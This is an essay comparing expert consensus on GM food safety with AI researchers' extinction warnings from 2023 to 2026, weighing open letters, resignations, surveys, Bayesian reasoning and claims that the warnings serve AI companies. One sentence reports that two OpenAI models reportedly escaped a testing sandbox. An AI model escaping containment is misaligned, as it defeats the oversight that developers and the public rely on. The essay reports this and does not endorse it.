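# Reversed roles of scientific consensus in the GM crop and AI risk debates

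## Who warned and who reassured in the two debates

Scientists have played very different parts in the long public debates over the safety of genetically modified (GM) crops and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies began selling GM crops in the mid-1990s. Scientific academies and health agencies examined the food and mostly judged it as safe as other food, while environmental campaigners, especially in Europe, fought to keep the crops out of fields and shops. The debate over advanced AI reached a wide public in 2023. Many of the gravest warnings come from people who built the technology, some of whom think it could kill everyone, while other researchers in the field call those warnings exaggerated.

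People have drawn lessons from this contrast about whom to believe and who should decide. Those lessons depend on exactly what the scientific bodies concluded about GM food and on whether the AI warnings have comparable standing.

### What scientific bodies concluded about GM food

Conventional breeders cross plants and select among the offspring, so they mostly work with the genes the parents carry. Genetic engineers insert or change specific DNA directly, and they can take a gene from an unrelated species. Farmers have grown engineered crops mainly for two traits, insect resistance and herbicide resistance. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), and make a protein that damages the digestive system of certain insects when they eat the plant. Herbicide-resistant crops survive a weedkiller, most often glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the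 whole field and kill only the weeds. In 2015, varieties with one or both traits grew on about 12 percent of the world's planted cropland, according to the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). They took up 83 percent of the land under soybeans and 75 percent of the land under cotton, but fewer than ten crops had such varieties.

The same report contains the most careful official verdict. The National Academies advise the US government on science, and for this study they recruited a committee of 20 people from different disciplines. The committee heard 80 presenters with a wide range of views and received more than 700 documents and comments through its website. On health, it compared the chemical make-up of GM and conventional foods, reviewed animal-feeding experiments, and examined livestock records from before and after GM feed was introduced. It also compared disease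 trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, and western Europe, where they mostly had not. If the food caused a disease such as cancer, the trends should have diverged, but the committee found no sign that they had. Comparing the GM foods on sale with their conventional equivalents, it concluded that "no differences have been found that implicate a higher risk to human ...".

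The committee qualified this finding heavily. It noted that standard feeding experiments use so few animals that they can miss a real difference, that disease statistics are also biased, and that any new food, GM or not, might have subtle effects that careful study misses. The committee also declined to judge GM crops as a whole, on the grounds that experience with two traits is of little use in predicting the effects of the next one. It found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, though it did find that weeds in many places had evolved resistance to glyphosate.

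Four years earlier, the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had been much less reserved. In a statement against compulsory labels for GM food on 20 October 2012, it declared that "crop improvement by the modern molecular techniques of biotechnology is safe". It also made the narrower claim that eating GM ingredients is "no riskier" than eating the same foods from conventionally bred plants, and for this it cited the World Health Organization (WHO), the American Medical Association, the US National Academy of Sciences, the British Royal Society and "every other respected organization" to have examined the evidence.

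Not every organization on the board's list made the broad claim about the technique, as distinct from the narrow claim about the food people eat. In *Food, genetically modified* (2014), a set of answers to questions from member governments, WHO wrote that GM foods on the international market "are not likely to present risks for human health". WHO also wrote that it was "not possible to make general statements on the safety of all GM foods", because different organisms contain different genes and regulators need to assess them case by case.

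The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) collects the results of 50 projects on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), bringing the total since 1982 to more than 130 projects and over €300 million. In the overview chapter, Ioannis Economidis, Danuta Cichocka and Jens Högel concluded that GMOs "are not per se more risky than e.g. conventional plant breeding technologies". The AAAS board quoted that sentence as the European Union's finding. However, a legal notice at the front of the volume attributes the views in it to the authors alone, and the Commission never adopted the sentence as its own judgment.

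All four sources support the more modest claim that the GM foods on the market have shown no greater danger to health than their conventional equivalents.

### The opposition to GM crops

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the European campaigns against GM crops, joined by consumer organisations, farmers' groups and Green politicians. Besides toxicity, campaigners worried about new allergies, engineered genes spreading to wild plants and neighbouring fields, dependence on herbicides, and a few chemical companies gaining control of the seed market. WHO officials said European shoppers were receptive partly because the first GM products offered them no obvious benefit, such as a lower price or better taste, and partly because a run of food scares in the late 1990s, none involving GM food, had already damaged confidence in food safety.

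The EU authorised 18 GMOs between 1994 and 1998, according to the Canadian government's *Chronology* of the dispute, but in 1997 some member states began to ban products that the EU had already cleared, and authorisations stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU adopted rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Seven more governments promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and said they would not authorise any GMO until it was shown not to harm health or the environment. The Danish parliament's European affairs committee (Europaudvalget) reprinted both declarations in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). The governments cited precaution and the need to restore public confidence, and neither group cited a finding that GM food had hurt anyone.

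No EU law imposed the halt, so people call it a de facto moratorium. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, used that phrase at the time and added that "legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). The United States complained to the World Trade Organization, where a panel found that a general moratorium had been in force between June 1999 and August 2003, according to the US Trade Representative's case record, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. By then the Commission was conceding that the halt had no legal basis. David Byrne, the commissioner for health, called it "a consumer choice issue" and denied that public health was involved. The moratorium ended on 19 May 2004, when the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet corn from Syngenta, the first new approval since 1998, according to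 Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends*.

Eminent scientists and campaigners later clashed most sharply over Golden Rice, a GM rice containing beta-carotene, which the body converts to vitamin A. On 29 June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates published Support Precision Agriculture's *Laureates Letter Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)* (2016). They accused Greenpeace of misrepresenting the risks of GM crops and supporting the destruction of field trials, and called on it to give up its campaign. Vitamin A deficiency, they wrote, blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within twelve months. They closed by asking how many poor people must die before the world considers this "a crime against humanity". By December, 123 laureates had signed, according to the organisers' *Response to Greenpeace* (2016).

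Wilhelmina Pelegrina, a campaigner in the Philippines, replied for Greenpeace (2016) the next day. She said that nobody was blocking Golden Rice and that more than twenty years of research had failed to produce a crop anyone could buy. She argued that nobody had proved the rice cured vitamin A deficiency, that companies were promoting it to ease the way for more profitable GM crops, and that a varied diet would work better. She said almost nothing about whether the rice was safe to eat.

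The two sides were often disputing different claims. In *Why Science Can't Break the GMO Stalemate*, Doezema (2019) reviews a book by Mark Lynas, a British campaigner who had changed sides. One of his critics, she writes, the environmental writer George Monbiot, accepted that scientists agreed on the safety of GM food but objected to what corporate power does to people who have little power themselves. The dispute over the AAAS statement was similar. *A Contrary Perspective on the AAAS Board Statement*, a post from the US advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, mentions 21 academic scientists who protested against the statement. The reasons it lists, such as resistant weeds and herbicide use, are more about farming than about eating the crops.

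### Warnings from AI researchers, 2023 to 2026

Warnings that advanced AI could cause very large-scale harm are older than the current systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to the subject. In 2023, some of the most senior people in the field began to publicly endorse such warnings.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They said companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. They also objected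 that "unelected tech leaders" were making decisions that belonged to everyone, a complaint about authority as much as about danger.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence warning that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the world's two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not. Unlike the March letter, the statement did not commit anyone to a specific action, which probably helps explain why people with such different interests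 signed it.

The next large statement, published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, went much further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want the ban to stay until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the actor Stephen Fry. The number of signatories later passed 134,000.

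Defenders of GM crops cited agreement among scientists as a reason to allow a product. Under that first condition, the signatories treat the lack of agreement as a reason to hold a product back, and leave it to the developers to bring agreement about. Seven European governments placed the burden of proof similarly in 1999, when they refused to authorise any GMO until someone had shown it to be harmless. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, said the proposal was not a ban in the ordinary sense, but a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers believe has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

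Company employees were organising too. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the aim as having the tools ready in case one became necessary. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

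In September 2026 one resignation drew more attention than any of these letters. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher who stayed at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the figure was "not unreasonable". The science writer Philip Ball, who recounts these events in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio urged staff who care about safety to quit in "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

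Many experts reject the warnings about AI. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the research behind modern AI and who openly dismisses the danger they describe. Andrew Ng, another prominent machine-learning researcher, takes a similar view. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects instead to how news coverage decides who counts as an expert. Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of AI danger on the public, and others suspect the companies of commercial motives.

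Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, are among the most alarmed writers on AI, but even they grant that the field is divided. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page that accompanies the book, they read the division as a sign that the science is immature. They argue that immaturity is reassuring in most fields, because physicists who still disagreed about the nature of matter were in no position to build an atomic bomb. AI companies, however, can make their systems more powerful without understanding how they work, so disagreement in this field is not reassuring. This is a reasonable argument against taking disagreement as proof of safety. It does not independently support the view that the danger is real, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge by telling readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

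### Consensus, scientific bodies and lists of names

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a stated claim, reached through evidence and criticism. In the GM case, the claim is that GM foods on sale are no riskier to eat than other foods. The consensus does not cover every issue that comes with GM crops. Expert agencies have disagreed about the herbicide glyphosate, for example. In 2015 the WHO's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, and the European Food Safety Authority then concluded that it was unlikely to pose such a risk. Someone who cites "the consensus on GMOs" without naming a claim can end up applying it to claims with much less support.

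It also matters how people find out that experts agree. One way is to ask a scientific body, such as an academy, learned society or official panel, that issues collective judgments. The National Academies committee is an example of this process at its best. Its members had to work through the evidence, hear people who disagreed with them, and agree on a text that includes the awkward parts. Some bodies do less. The AAAS statement is a single page from a board of directors and relies on other people's reviews. Scientific bodies also attract suspicion. Greenpeace USA alleged in *California Prop 37* (Cray 2012) that the AAAS had longstanding ties to the GM seed company Monsanto. According to HealthyWomen's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds*, the group Food & Water Watch accused the National Academies of taking money from biotechnology firms and having "pro-GMO scientists"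 write their reports. Even so, critics of a committee report can examine its reasoning and dispute it.

An open letter lists the people who signed it but not those who declined, so readers can't tell what share of the field agrees. The signatories also need not be specialists. Of the laureates who first signed the letter against Greenpeace, 25 had won their prizes in physics, according to Physics Today's *More than 100 Nobel laureates call for end to opposition of GMOs* (2016). The laureates also made a stronger claim than the National Academies' expert committee had made six weeks earlier. They wrote that studies had repeatedly shown GM crops to be less damaging to the environment, whereas the committee had said only that it found no conclusive evidence of harm.

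Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so the worry is not confined to outsiders and cranks. Yudkowsky and Soares count more than 300 AI scientists among the signatories, which is enough to establish a serious body of opinion. Establishing a majority would require surveys that also reach people who never sign statements. Every item in the chronology above is a list, a resignation or one person's opinion. The AI half of the comparison therefore rests mainly on individuals, however distinguished, while the GM half rests mainly on scientific bodies, which is a different kind of evidence.

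### The reversal claim

In the GM debate, the main scientific bodies judged that the GM foods on sale were no riskier to health than conventional foods, and most of the organised opposition came from campaigners. In the AI debate, many prominent researchers and developers warn that future systems could cause a catastrophe, and much of the reassurance comes from other researchers in the field. On this account, experts have taken on the role of warning the public, which activists had in the GM debate.

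The contrast between reassuring GM scientists and worried AI researchers may be too neat. Molecular biologists raised the first alarm about genetic engineering, in a public letter in 1974, and surveys of AI researchers show more mixed views than the open letters do. The two groups were also answering different kinds of question, since the GM committees compared foods people were already eating, while the AI researchers are forecasting what machines nobody has built yet will do.

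People who invoke the reversal usually want it to settle a further question, but they disagree about which one. One question is whether a warning from the people who build a technology gives a government more legitimate grounds for restricting it than campaigners' objections gave for restricting GM crops, or whether that decision belongs to the public whatever the experts think. Another is about trust, since anyone who told the public to believe scientists about GM food has to explain whether the same advice holds for AI, and which scientists to believe. The last is whether a charge of fearmongering, or spreading fear beyond what the evidence supports, is any less fair when the person raising the alarm helped to invent the technology. Scientists and their allies made that charge against Greenpeace, and sceptics now make it against Hinton and Hubinger.

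## The view that researchers' warnings deserve more weight than activists' warnings did

Some people think the comparison with GM crops makes AI look more worrying. The campaigners who opposed GM crops mostly stood outside biotechnology and had little to lose if the industry failed. Hinton and Bengio spent their careers on the methods behind modern AI, and Coxon gave up a job at one of the leading companies. Researchers have ordinary reasons to speak well of their own field, so when they warn that it could kill people on a very large scale, the warning is more surprising than the same one from a campaign group and, on this view, better evidence.

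### The atomic scientists as a precedent

Charlie Harrison posts as charlieh943 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose readers often worry about AI. He studied GM protests to find out whether protesters could win a pause in AI development, as European campaigners had won a de facto moratorium on GM crops. A reader suggested counting how many past protest movements look right in hindsight, and gave the campaign against GM crops as one that looks wrong. Harrison asked which movements belonged in the count, and replied that AI protests were unusual because "many AI researchers are themselves protesting". The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* might therefore be a better comparison than Greenpeace and the farmers when judging how well different groups know their subject.

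Scientists who had helped build the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to warn the public about those weapons. Because they knew the physics at first hand, nobody could plausibly accuse them of misunderstanding it or disliking science. Hinton and Bengio can claim the same standing when they warn about AI.

The atomic scientists had a much stronger case, though. By the time they started the magazine, the bomb had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so nobody disputed that it worked. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of global catastrophe. They cite no poll, but the guess is plausible. AI researchers are warning about systems that do not exist yet, and some of their most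 eminent colleagues deny that there is any danger. Harrison's precedent shows that people who build a technology can be right to raise the alarm about it, but one case can't show how often they are right.

### How far a warning should change someone's mind

A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that it is likelier if the danger is real than if it is not. If a group would say the same thing in either case, its warning should change nobody's mind. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

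odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

The odds are the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it is not. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the warning should change those odds.

How much a warning should raise concern depends on who gives it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 2,000 new technologies, 100 are dangerous, so the chance of danger before any warning is 5 percent. A campaign group that distrusts new technology in general warns about 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 60 percent of the harmless ones, giving 90 correct warnings and 1,140 false alarms. A technology the group warns about therefore has a 90 in 1,230 chance of being dangerous, or about 7 percent. The result is very different for researchers who rarely speak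 against their own field.

| Who warns (all numbers invented) | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners who would probably warn either way | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 7% |
| Researchers who rarely warn against their own field | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | about 30% |
| The same researchers with more false alarms | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | about 10% |

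The researchers in the second row miss more than half of the real dangers, but their warning still deserves far more weight than the campaigners' because they rarely raise a false alarm. In the third row, they spot real dangers just as well but warn about harmless things more often, and that alone removes most of the effect.

The conclusion also depends on how likely danger seemed beforehand. Someone who initially put the chance at one in a thousand would still put it below 1 percent after hearing the researchers in the second row. Two people who trust Hinton equally can therefore disagree about whether to be afraid.

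The history of the GM protests partly supports the high false-alarm rate in the first row. No accident had shown GM food to be harmful. As charlieh943 notes, movements that had been organising since the 1980s took advantage of "trigger events" in the late 1990s. The best known were the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and neither provided evidence about GM crops. The protests would probably have grown whether or not the food was dangerous. This criticism is fair only for the campaigners' claims about health, because their warnings about herbicides had more evidence behind them, as the spread of resistant weeds showed.

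For AI, most of the argument is about whether researchers belong in the second row or the third. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers one reason to choose the third. It lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier threats that people expected to end civilisation, and observes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". This record offers limited reassurance, because nobody would be around to write the article if one of the predictions had come true in full, and the dangers of nuclear war and global warming remain. The list also consists of popular fears, so it is better evidence about the public's false alarms than about those of specialists.

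The behaviour of AI researchers is a better reason for doubt. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety from the leading laboratories since 2023. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 110 million views, and that millions of people discovered that leading researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of human extinction. When such talk is routine, one more warning is not very surprising. But researchers would also talk this way if the danger were real and they could see it coming. The false-alarm rate depends on how often the same people would have warned about a harmless version of AI, which nobody can observe. An estimate of 0.05 or 0.2 is therefore a judgment about the culture of the field, including whether alarm is good for business.

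### Whether the people who build AI can foresee its effects

A person can be very good at building AI systems but no better than anyone else at predicting their effects on the world. Those effects depend partly on governments, armies, companies and ordinary users, which a degree in machine learning doesn't cover. Ball thinks AI companies have encouraged people to forget this by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand. He adds that politicians and journalists have few resources for answering scientists.

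Emily Bender complains about how journalists pick their experts, but she also has a deeper objection. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quote their own view that "doomers" and "boosters" are two sides of the same coin. They argue that both camps believe AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful. If that shared belief is mistaken, years spent in the industry may only make the mistake harder to notice.

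Even people who ask AI researchers for forecasts accept part of this criticism. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them "in a good position to make educated guesses", but caution that their expertise is in AI research. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that this survey treated its respondents as if they had privileged access to the relevant knowledge. They argue that asking for a probability hides how unsure researchers are and how much they differ. In their own 2024 survey, they asked respondents to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. The many different answers included criminals, misinformation, lost jobs and hype. Many of these worries concern what people will do with AI, which computer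 scientists are not specially qualified to predict.

The objection is much weaker against some parts of a warning than others. Besides giving his estimate of more than 10 percent, Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, according to Fortune. Hubinger leads the company's Alignment Science team, which works on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He would almost certainly know if Anthropic had such a plan, whereas his 10 percent estimate is a well-informed guess. The same distinction applies to the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software. Staff are well placed to judge how serious such an incident is, while outsiders usually have to rely on someone else's account.

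No other profession could take over the forecasting either. Sociologists, economists and linguists have no record of predicting AI catastrophes correctly, because none has happened. LeCun has the same problem, since his dismissal of the danger is also a forecast. The objection is a good reason to take Hinton's numbers less seriously, but not to prefer anyone else's.

### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, drew a curve of how uncertain people are at different distances from a technology. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the technical knowledge. It falls to a trough among those one step away, who use the technology or have committed themselves to it, and rises again among those who feel alienated from it. MacKenzie called it an oversimplification to assume that people trust a technology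 more as they come to know it better.

The engineers have seen the failed tests and know which assumptions are doubtful, whereas a manager or a customer may see only the final result. Sometimes the experts hide their doubts. In *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of infectious disease modelling, one modeller describes how hard it is to persuade a policymaker to rely on a model while explaining that the model "is wrong". Another worries that if modellers are too open about their uncertainty, officials will ignore advice that the modellers think important.

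For AI, this is a reason to listen when researchers inside a company say that they do not understand its systems, and to discount confident assurances from executives, investors and enthusiastic customers. But doubt about a technology is different from pessimism about it, and the trough does not support confident predictions of disaster. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 percent" fits the pattern quite well, because it mostly expresses doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is close to certainty, and MacKenzie's curve does not make it more credible. The curve also gives no reason to favor either Hinton or LeCun, since they won the same prize for work on the same technology.

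It is uncertain whether AI researchers follow this pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their survey that there is more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology, but their published figures support this only loosely. The figures show that researchers disagree, which can happen even if most people on each side are quite sure of themselves. For example, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey did not define, is inevitable, while 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent did neither. When asked what material companies should be free to train their models on, only 5 percent of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25 percent of the British public.

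Myanna Lahsen (2005) observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found a different problem. The modellers were sometimes worse than users at identifying their own models' shortcomings. She also had trouble separating producers from users, partly because people in several places helped make the models. The same difficulty arises with AI, where one person trains a model, another tests it for dangerous behaviour and a third studies it from a university, and each knows it in a different way. Someone who works with a model every day may know how it fails and still be a poor judge of whether those failures could lead to a catastrophe.

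### Shared arguments and silent colleagues

Bender and colleagues describe the people who issue these warnings as a "subculture" within the industry that believes it is building a machine god. The description is hostile, but it points to a real weakness in counting signatures, because the signers may have influenced one another. In the second row of the table, a researcher's warning raised the chance of danger from 5 to 30 percent. If a second researcher reached the same conclusion independently, their likelihood ratios of 8 would multiply to 64, and the chance would rise to 77 percent. If the second researcher warned only because the first had been persuasive, the chance would stay at 30 percent.

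Real researchers fall somewhere in between. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but they work for a handful of companies, presumably read much of the same research, and sometimes move from one company to another, as Coxon did, so their signatures amount to far fewer than a thousand independent judgments. Hinton and Bengio are better witnesses in this respect because they made their names in AI long before they became known for warning about it. It is hard to argue that they came to the field through a subculture that worried about it.

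Shared reasoning also doesn't in itself show that a group is wrong. Biologists who accept evolution have mostly read the same textbooks, but they agree because the case for it is good. When a community of like-minded people shares an argument, it makes sense to count the argument once and then examine it.

The silence of researchers who have not warned is harder to interpret. To find people for their survey, O'Donovan and colleagues listed 165,226 authors of AI-related papers from 2020 to early 2024. The 300 or so AI scientists whom Yudkowsky and Soares count among the signatories of the extinction statement would make up about 0.2 percent of that list. This comparison exaggerates the silence, because many of those authors only apply AI to other subjects, and probably nobody asked most of them to sign. Surveys are a much better guide than silence, which is weak evidence when it comes from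 people who seldom speak up. On the invented figures for the cautious researchers, hearing nothing from them would lower the chance of danger only from 5 percent to about 3 percent.

Some researchers, including LeCun and Andrew Ng, have publicly disputed the warnings, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers working in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. These opinions count as evidence of safety, but the reasoning that gives insiders' warnings extra weight also gives their reassurances less. People tend to defend their own field, so these researchers might well offer the same reassurances if the danger were real.

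Anyone who accepts that rule for AI must also accept it for GM crops, where plant scientists were vouching for a technology that many of them used. The rule matters less for GM crops because the National Academies committee could cite feeding experiments, livestock records and disease trends, which a suspicious reader could check. No such records can exist for an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so people rely much more on who is speaking.

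### What disagreement among experts indicates

Yudkowsky and Soares read the split between Hinton and LeCun as a sign of an immature science, and they compare AI today to alchemy. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow nuclear bombs without knowing how they worked. Two-thirds of the most decorated physicists say the devices may release radiation that will kill distant civilians, and ask everyone to look at their reasons. The remaining third call this ridiculous and say that someone is always predicting doom. They argue that nobody in that world should find the disagreement comforting, and that the engineers probably should not be allowed to keep growing bigger bombs.

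The story's proportions come from the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, two of whom are worried and one of whom is not, which is a very small sample. The story also gives the dissenting physicists nothing to say, which matches Yudkowsky and Soares's view that their real opponents dismiss the concerns without much counterargument. That is unfair to some of them, such as Bender and her co-authors, who argue that the worried researchers are wrong to assume the technology will become autonomous and powerful. A physicist in the story could not make a similar argument, because the bombs are already going off.

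The disagreement among researchers is hardly a sign of danger, even if it is not reassuring. Researchers in an immature field would probably be about as likely to disagree if the technology were harmless as if it were deadly, so their disagreement should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that insiders deserve special trust. They report that Hinton's independent estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50 percent. If the field is still at the stage of alchemy, then long experience in it is a poor guide to what its machines will eventually do. That would be an equally good reason to distrust LeCun's reassurance and Hinton's estimate.

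## The view that AI warnings serve the companies that issue them

Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman still run companies that sell AI. In the days after Coxon resigned, both called for slower development, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that some people then asked what the executives had to gain.

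Critics suspect that the warnings advertise a powerful product, distract from harms AI already causes, or persuade governments to write rules that suit the largest companies. These charges lead to different predictions, so evidence against one may not refute another.

### The charges

A company that says its product could wipe out humanity is also telling customers that the product is very powerful. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander rejects the charge that such warnings are marketing, but he states it well: if AI is smart enough to kill everyone, it must be smart enough for your business. Ball thinks AI executives imply that the technology is dangerous precisely because it is "the product of their special genius". When Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, Quartz wrote that it "also reads as a positioning statement" and counted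 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If the warnings are advertising, they should have started when people had something to sell, and should come mainly from those people.

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, a column for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She thinks guessing what the executives really believe is a waste of time. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) calls the press's obsession with doomsday a "misdirection" from the collapse of the US agencies that should be regulating AI companies. If they are right, we would expect people who hear about extinction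 to pay less attention to AI's other problems.

According to Alexander, the most popular charge is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they regulate, for example by shutting out competitors. Both the left and the right make this charge. Writing from the left, Matt Stoller (2026) said in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that AI executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic". Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation of several trillion dollars. Stoller doubted that the leading companies had a sustainable business, because they were competing fiercely with each other and with cheaper Chinese models.

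David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, made a similar charge. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop pretending that the government must suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel". He added that if they wanted to avoid building superintelligence, they could simply agree not to. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. If the capture charge is right, the companies will ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves.

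### Alexander's rebuttal

Alexander published his reply in October 2026. He thinks many arguments about AI are hard to settle, but he calls these stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

Alexander first argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10 percent or more. He also points to Hinton and Bengio, and to people who left AI companies. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and started a non-profit research group. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too. LeCun, on the other hand, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

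This is good evidence against the advertising charge, since university professors don't sell chatbots. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the charge were true.

Some of Alexander's examples support his case less clearly than he suggests. He counts Hinton among the unaffiliated, but Hinton worked for Google until 2023. Kokotajlo risked losing his shares, but OpenAI later said it had never cancelled any that a former employee had already earned. Bode says Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Employees at technology companies usually earn their shares over several years, so Coxon mostly gave up future pay, though that may still have been a large sum. Alexander also claims that people inside AI companies are no more likely to raise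 the alarm than people outside. The survey figures he quotes can't support this, because he doesn't break them down by employer.

Alexander's second reason is that the leaders were worried long before they had companies to promote. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

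The 2013 conversation is hard to explain as a marketing plan, and the plan Amodei proposed in 2026 clearly resembles what he wanted in 2017. But this evidence covers only Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but says the same can't be said of Altman or Musk.

The main weakness in Alexander's case is that a sincere belief can also be commercially useful. He answers people who think the executives are lying, but several of the better critics don't think that. Karpf argues that Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Ball suspects that the technology companies have come to believe their own myth.

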